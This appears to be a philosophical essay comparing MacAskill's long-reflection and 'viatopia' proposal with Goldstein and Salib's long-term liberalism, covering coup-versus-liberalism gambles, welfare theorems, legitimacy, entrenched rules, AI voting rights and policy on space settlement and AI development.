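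The definition does not settle this, because it describes a kind of society and does not tell anyone how to choose between gambles. Maximising the chance of reaching a viatopia favours the coup, which has a 20% chance of reaching one while the liberal strategy has none, but maximising expected value favours the liberal strategy. MacAskill has criticised a rule much like the first one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) objects that this rule treats nearly all futures as either near-worthless or near-best. It would be odd for MacAskill to reject that division and then treat a future worth 45% as a failure because it fell short of 50%.

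The example also uses a different scale from the definition. Goldstein and Salib measure value against the physical maximum, while MacAskill measures it against an outcome at the 99.99th percentile, which could be a good deal lower. If that outcome were worth 90% of the physical maximum, the threshold would be 45%, and the liberal society would be a viatopia too.

The definition also treats an outcome as the whole history of a society. MacAskill adds this so that people who think a dictator's path to power taints everything that follows can deny that such a future is near-best, however kind the dictator turns out to be.

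The liberal strategy wins partly because of the numbers in the example, which is a harder problem for both sides. Goldstein and Salib also consider a liberal future worth only 15%, which would still beat the coup. But MacAskill expects the future, as things stand, to be worth less than 10%. The table adds a liberal future worth 8% and a coup that is less likely to succeed, on the assumption that a failed coup leads to a future worth nothing.

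| Value of the liberal future | Value of a coup with a 20% chance of success | Value of a coup with a 5% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the coup with a 20% chance is slightly better than liberalism. MacAskill would probably reply that 20% is far too high, since he thinks that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views and that people who seize total power tend to be worse than average. A failed coup could also be much worse than nothing. If it led to a tyranny worth −5, the expected value of trying would fall from 10 to 6, and liberalism would again be better.

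Goldstein and Salib are in a similar position, because they defend liberalism as the set of institutions likely to produce the most value. They say it would be the best choice even at 10% if nothing else did as well. Someone who believed the numbers in the last row would then have to conclude that the coup was better. A liberal who thinks people have a right to govern themselves could reject the coup whatever the numbers were. On this point, the viatopian and the long-term liberal are both less firmly committed to liberalism than many ordinary liberals.

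### Ord and Goldstein on what markets achieve

In January 2026, before the paper appeared, Goldstein proposed on the forum that markets might be the best path to viatopia. Governments would ensure that there was more than one superintelligence, tax activities that harm third parties, and leave the rest to markets. He cited the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which he took to suggest that markets without failures such as monopoly or pollution maximise social welfare.

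Ord replied that this is a common misconception. Under the first theorem, a market without failures reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Such an outcome could be wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion. Ord granted that this extreme case might not fit Goldstein's proposal, since people who trade freely might all end up at least as well off as they are now. But billions could still be as poor as they are today.

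Efficient outcomes can differ in total welfare. Suppose two people share 100 loaves of bread, and each always wants more. Every division that wastes no bread is efficient, including one that gives 99 loaves to one person and one to the other. If each person's welfare is the square root of the number of loaves they receive, that division produces a total welfare of about 11, while an equal division produces about 14.

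Under the second theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome, including the fairest, if people start with the right shares. Ord pointed out that in such cases the redistribution is often responsible for most of the result. Goldstein agreed that he had not said enough about this. He still thought it worth considering whether markets, taxes and transfers would be enough, and thought this a better starting point than designing new institutions from scratch. The later paper states the theorems correctly and relies on taxes and transfers to correct inequality.

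Ord was right about the theorems, and the correction matters for the long reflection because somebody has to choose the starting shares. It depends on whose interests count. Markets cannot make that choice because they respond only to those who already have something to spend, which excludes chickens and would exclude digital minds owned by someone else.

Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights to AI systems that have their own goals, mainly so that these systems have a reason to behave well. This argument applies only to systems that could cause trouble, so a mind that suffers and cannot resist would gain rights only if people came to care about it.

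Yet Goldstein and Salib are not convinced that moral progress is an important part of the case for liberalism, since markets can serve selfish people well. They suggest that permanently fixed values might be compatible with the best futures, as long as the people who hold them trade in efficient and well-governed markets. They concede that lock-in would be more worrying if welfare consists of something other than satisfied preferences, such as pleasure or friendship, or if preferences are all that matters but the market leaves out some of the beings who have them. The two sides probably differ most deeply over the importance of moral progress, because someone who thinks it matters little has much less reason to wait for it.

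### Who authorised anyone to steer humanity

Schliesser (2022), a political philosopher, makes a more basic complaint in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, which is that MacAskill never explains what gives him and "his fellow self-elect" the authority to legislate for much of the future. Schliesser adds in a later post in the series that neither living people nor future ones have consented. He also finds it strange that anyone would want to influence which values get locked in, because most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting lock-in are the work of conquerors.

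Schliesser connects this to an argument by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas that people's most basic interest is in not having to help pursue goals they find repugnant, rather than in choosing their own. People whose conscience is violated become indignant, and Schliesser expects them to resist. MacAskill wants to preserve a variety of values, but Schliesser thinks this is different from accepting that many people will never want to explore or revise theirs. Someone could preserve every tradition as material for an inquiry and still show little respect for people who refuse to join the inquiry.

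Writing a book is not legislating, and Schliesser grants that MacAskill proposes nothing illegal. The objection is stronger against people who would act on the book without asking anyone else, such as wealthy donors or the officials of one powerful country. But it applies equally to people who would act if nobody planned anything. MacAskill complains to 80,000 Hours that a handful of AI companies now decide how systems used by millions of people will behave. Nobody authorised them to do so on humanity's behalf, and the first settlers of another star system would have no such authorisation to choose its laws either.

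A defender can reply that waiting requires less authority than acting, since it leaves more for later people to decide. The minimal version could also get its authority from treaties that elected parliaments ratify. It would then have the same legitimacy as other treaties and the same gaps, since citizens of dictatorships would have had no say and future people cannot have one.

Short lists of prohibitions do fairly well by Kukathas's standard. A ban on starships does not make anyone serve a goal they find repugnant. The exception is someone who believes that spreading life through the galaxy is a duty, because centuries of enforced waiting would seriously violate their conscience. A plan to guide everyone towards morally exploratory values would violate many more consciences, so Schliesser's objection gives a defender of the long reflection another reason to restrict actions without trying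 to shape people's characters.

### Locking in a little

Defenders of the long reflection cannot avoid lock-in altogether, as MacAskill accepts in his lock-in paradox. In his list for viatopia, he wants to keep many futures possible, but also to make the arrangements that keep them possible hard to overturn. He told 80,000 Hours that the aim was "locking in a method that doesn't involve lock-in itself".

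German history shows why people might want this and how they might do it. In March 1933, the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The vote met the constitution's requirement of a two-thirds majority, although the police had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. The constitution that West Germany adopted in 1949 forbade any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. It left almost everything else open to change, and even allowed the German people to replace it with a new constitution that they had freely adopted.

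So the paradox also arises outside the long reflection. Liberals entrench rights against majorities, and Goldstein and Salib would entrench some new rules for AI. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could buy an election. One million AI voters, doubling in number every month, would outnumber four billion human voters within a year. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the AI systems' total share of the vote, limiting how fast they can reproduce, or giving new ones randomly varied political views. They think many such rules should be constitutional, so that an ordinary majority could not change them.

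They also mention that the law might require new AI systems to have basic liberal values. That could shape the values of most minds that will ever exist, which goes further than anything in the minimal version. It may be a good idea, but people who recommend it can hardly object to the long reflection merely because it locks something in. A better test for either side is whether later people could still change everything the rule was not meant to protect. A cap on AI votes would pass more easily than a rule about what AI systems may believe.

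### Where the two would part

The reformulated proposal still differs from ordinary liberalism, but much less than the early statements did. Both sides want to prevent coups and keep power divided, and both accept entrenched rules. They would disagree about a few policies, most of which concern when people may do something. In the table, the middle column follows Goldstein and Salib, and the right-hand column combines MacAskill's suggestions with what the minimal version implies.

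| Policy | Long-term liberals | Defenders of a limited reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Settling other star systems | Hand out property rights and let people go | Wait until other countries have agreed |
| Owning resources in space | Hold auctions, or let the first arrivals keep what they claim | Leave distant claims open, so that arriving first gives no right to keep them |
| Speed of AI development | Avoid special taxes on computing power, and correct inequality through general taxes and transfers | Slow down once AI systems can do most AI research |
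| Votes for AI systems | Extend the vote to those with their own values, with entrenched safeguards | Wait, if humans could not later take back the power this gives |
| Who builds superintelligence | Several competing developers | Possibly a coalition of democracies, if the alternative is a single country |

MacAskill does not support a general pause on AI now, which narrows the disagreement. He told 80,000 Hours that if today's leading companies stopped training new models, less scrupulous ones would catch up. Companies could also keep stockpiling chips, so progress might be faster and more dangerous once somebody broke the pause. He would slow down later, when AI systems are doing AI research themselves, and perhaps let a panel of eminent scientists declare that this point had come. Goldstein and Salib have not said whether they would oppose such a brief slowdown, though they would probably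 want to know who could end it.

The last row of the table is the most awkward for MacAskill. When Wiblin asked how an international project to build superintelligence fits with his fear of concentrated power, MacAskill admitted "a huge tension". He has explored how to design such a project mainly because he thinks one run by the United States alone would be worse. Any single democracy might become authoritarian, but five are unlikely to all do so. If each had an independent 20% chance, all five would become authoritarian only about once in 3,000 cases. At least one would do so about 67% of the time, however, so the coalition would need rules that work even with a dictatorship among its members. Goldstein's preference for several competing developers avoids this problem, but it would mean a race between them.

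Suppose nearly every country voted freely to auction off the galaxy next year and begin settling it, nobody alive objected, and the buyers would pay for any harm they did to others. Goldstein and Salib would have little reason to stop them. Defenders of the reflection would still think it a mistake, because people who all agree can be wrong, as they once were about slavery. But under the minimal version, a large enough majority can lift the limit, so the defenders could only try to change people's minds. The two positions would lead to different laws only while countries disagreed, when a liberal might let the willing ones start settling and a defender would ask them to wait for the rest.
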